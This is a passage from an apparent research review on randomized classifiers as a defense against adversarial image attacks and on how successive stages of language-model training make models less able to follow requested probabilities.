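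Later researchers assumed an attacker who knows the defense. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a zero-sum game and proves that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. For example, suppose one change to a picture fools classifier A, another fools classifier B, and none fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use will always succeed. If the defender chooses between them by a coin toss after the attacker has submitted the picture, each attempt works only half the time. On a standard set of small photographs, the paper's method labeled 55 percent correctly under an attack that adapted to the defense, compared with 42 percent for a common defense that trains the classifier on altered pictures. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*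 (2021) extends the theory to a broader class that includes randomized neural networks.

Some of the benefit of randomness doesn't require unpredictability. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) considers classifiers that add random noise to each picture before labeling it. A designer can draw several sets of noise in advance, use the same ones every time, and take a majority vote of the resulting labels. The new classifier performs about as well and is deterministic, so it always gives the same picture the same label, which is desirable when the decision is important. The noise seems to help these classifiers because the vote combines many slightly different versions of the picture, whereas the defense in the coin-toss example works only if the attacker doesn't know the result.

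### What training has favored

In most of the evidence, training makes language models less random. Jang and colleagues measured the effect of training in OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage. They used the same scale as before, on which 0 means a model follows the requested odds perfectly.

| Stage of training | Average distance from the requested odds |
|---|---|
| Predicting text | 0.236 |
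| Imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| Learning from answers a program can check | 0.442 |

Not all further training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Yang and Zhang suggest that reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer causes the decline. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues found the same decline in a Mistral model whose instruction tuning, according to public descriptions, involved no reinforcement learning.

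None of these stages involved an exploiter. Training that scores answers one at a time favors predictable answers. If the right answer is A in 70 percent of cases and nothing else distinguishes the cases, always answering A scores 70 percent, while answering A at random 70 percent of the time scores only 58 percent on average. An expected utility maximizer would also always choose the likelier answer when nobody is trying to predict it.

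Reasoning seems to have made the models in Foster's experiments more coherent, in that their choices depended more consistently on the prizes, but it also made their choices less random. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately, it chose an action 29 percentage points less often when the action was labeled J than when it was labeled F, although the label had no effect on the prizes. When the models reasoned first, the order of the options mattered mainly where the prizes left them indifferent. However, these experiments don't test whether training makes models satisfy the axioms.

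There is less evidence that the market selects against predictable models. Foster leaves open whether opponents will learn to exploit these habits in practice, and none of these studies tracked whether users abandoned models that lost money by being predictable. Owners who noticed such losses could easily remedy them by specifying the odds and supplying a random-number generator. This would make the agent harder to predict without changing the language model inside it.
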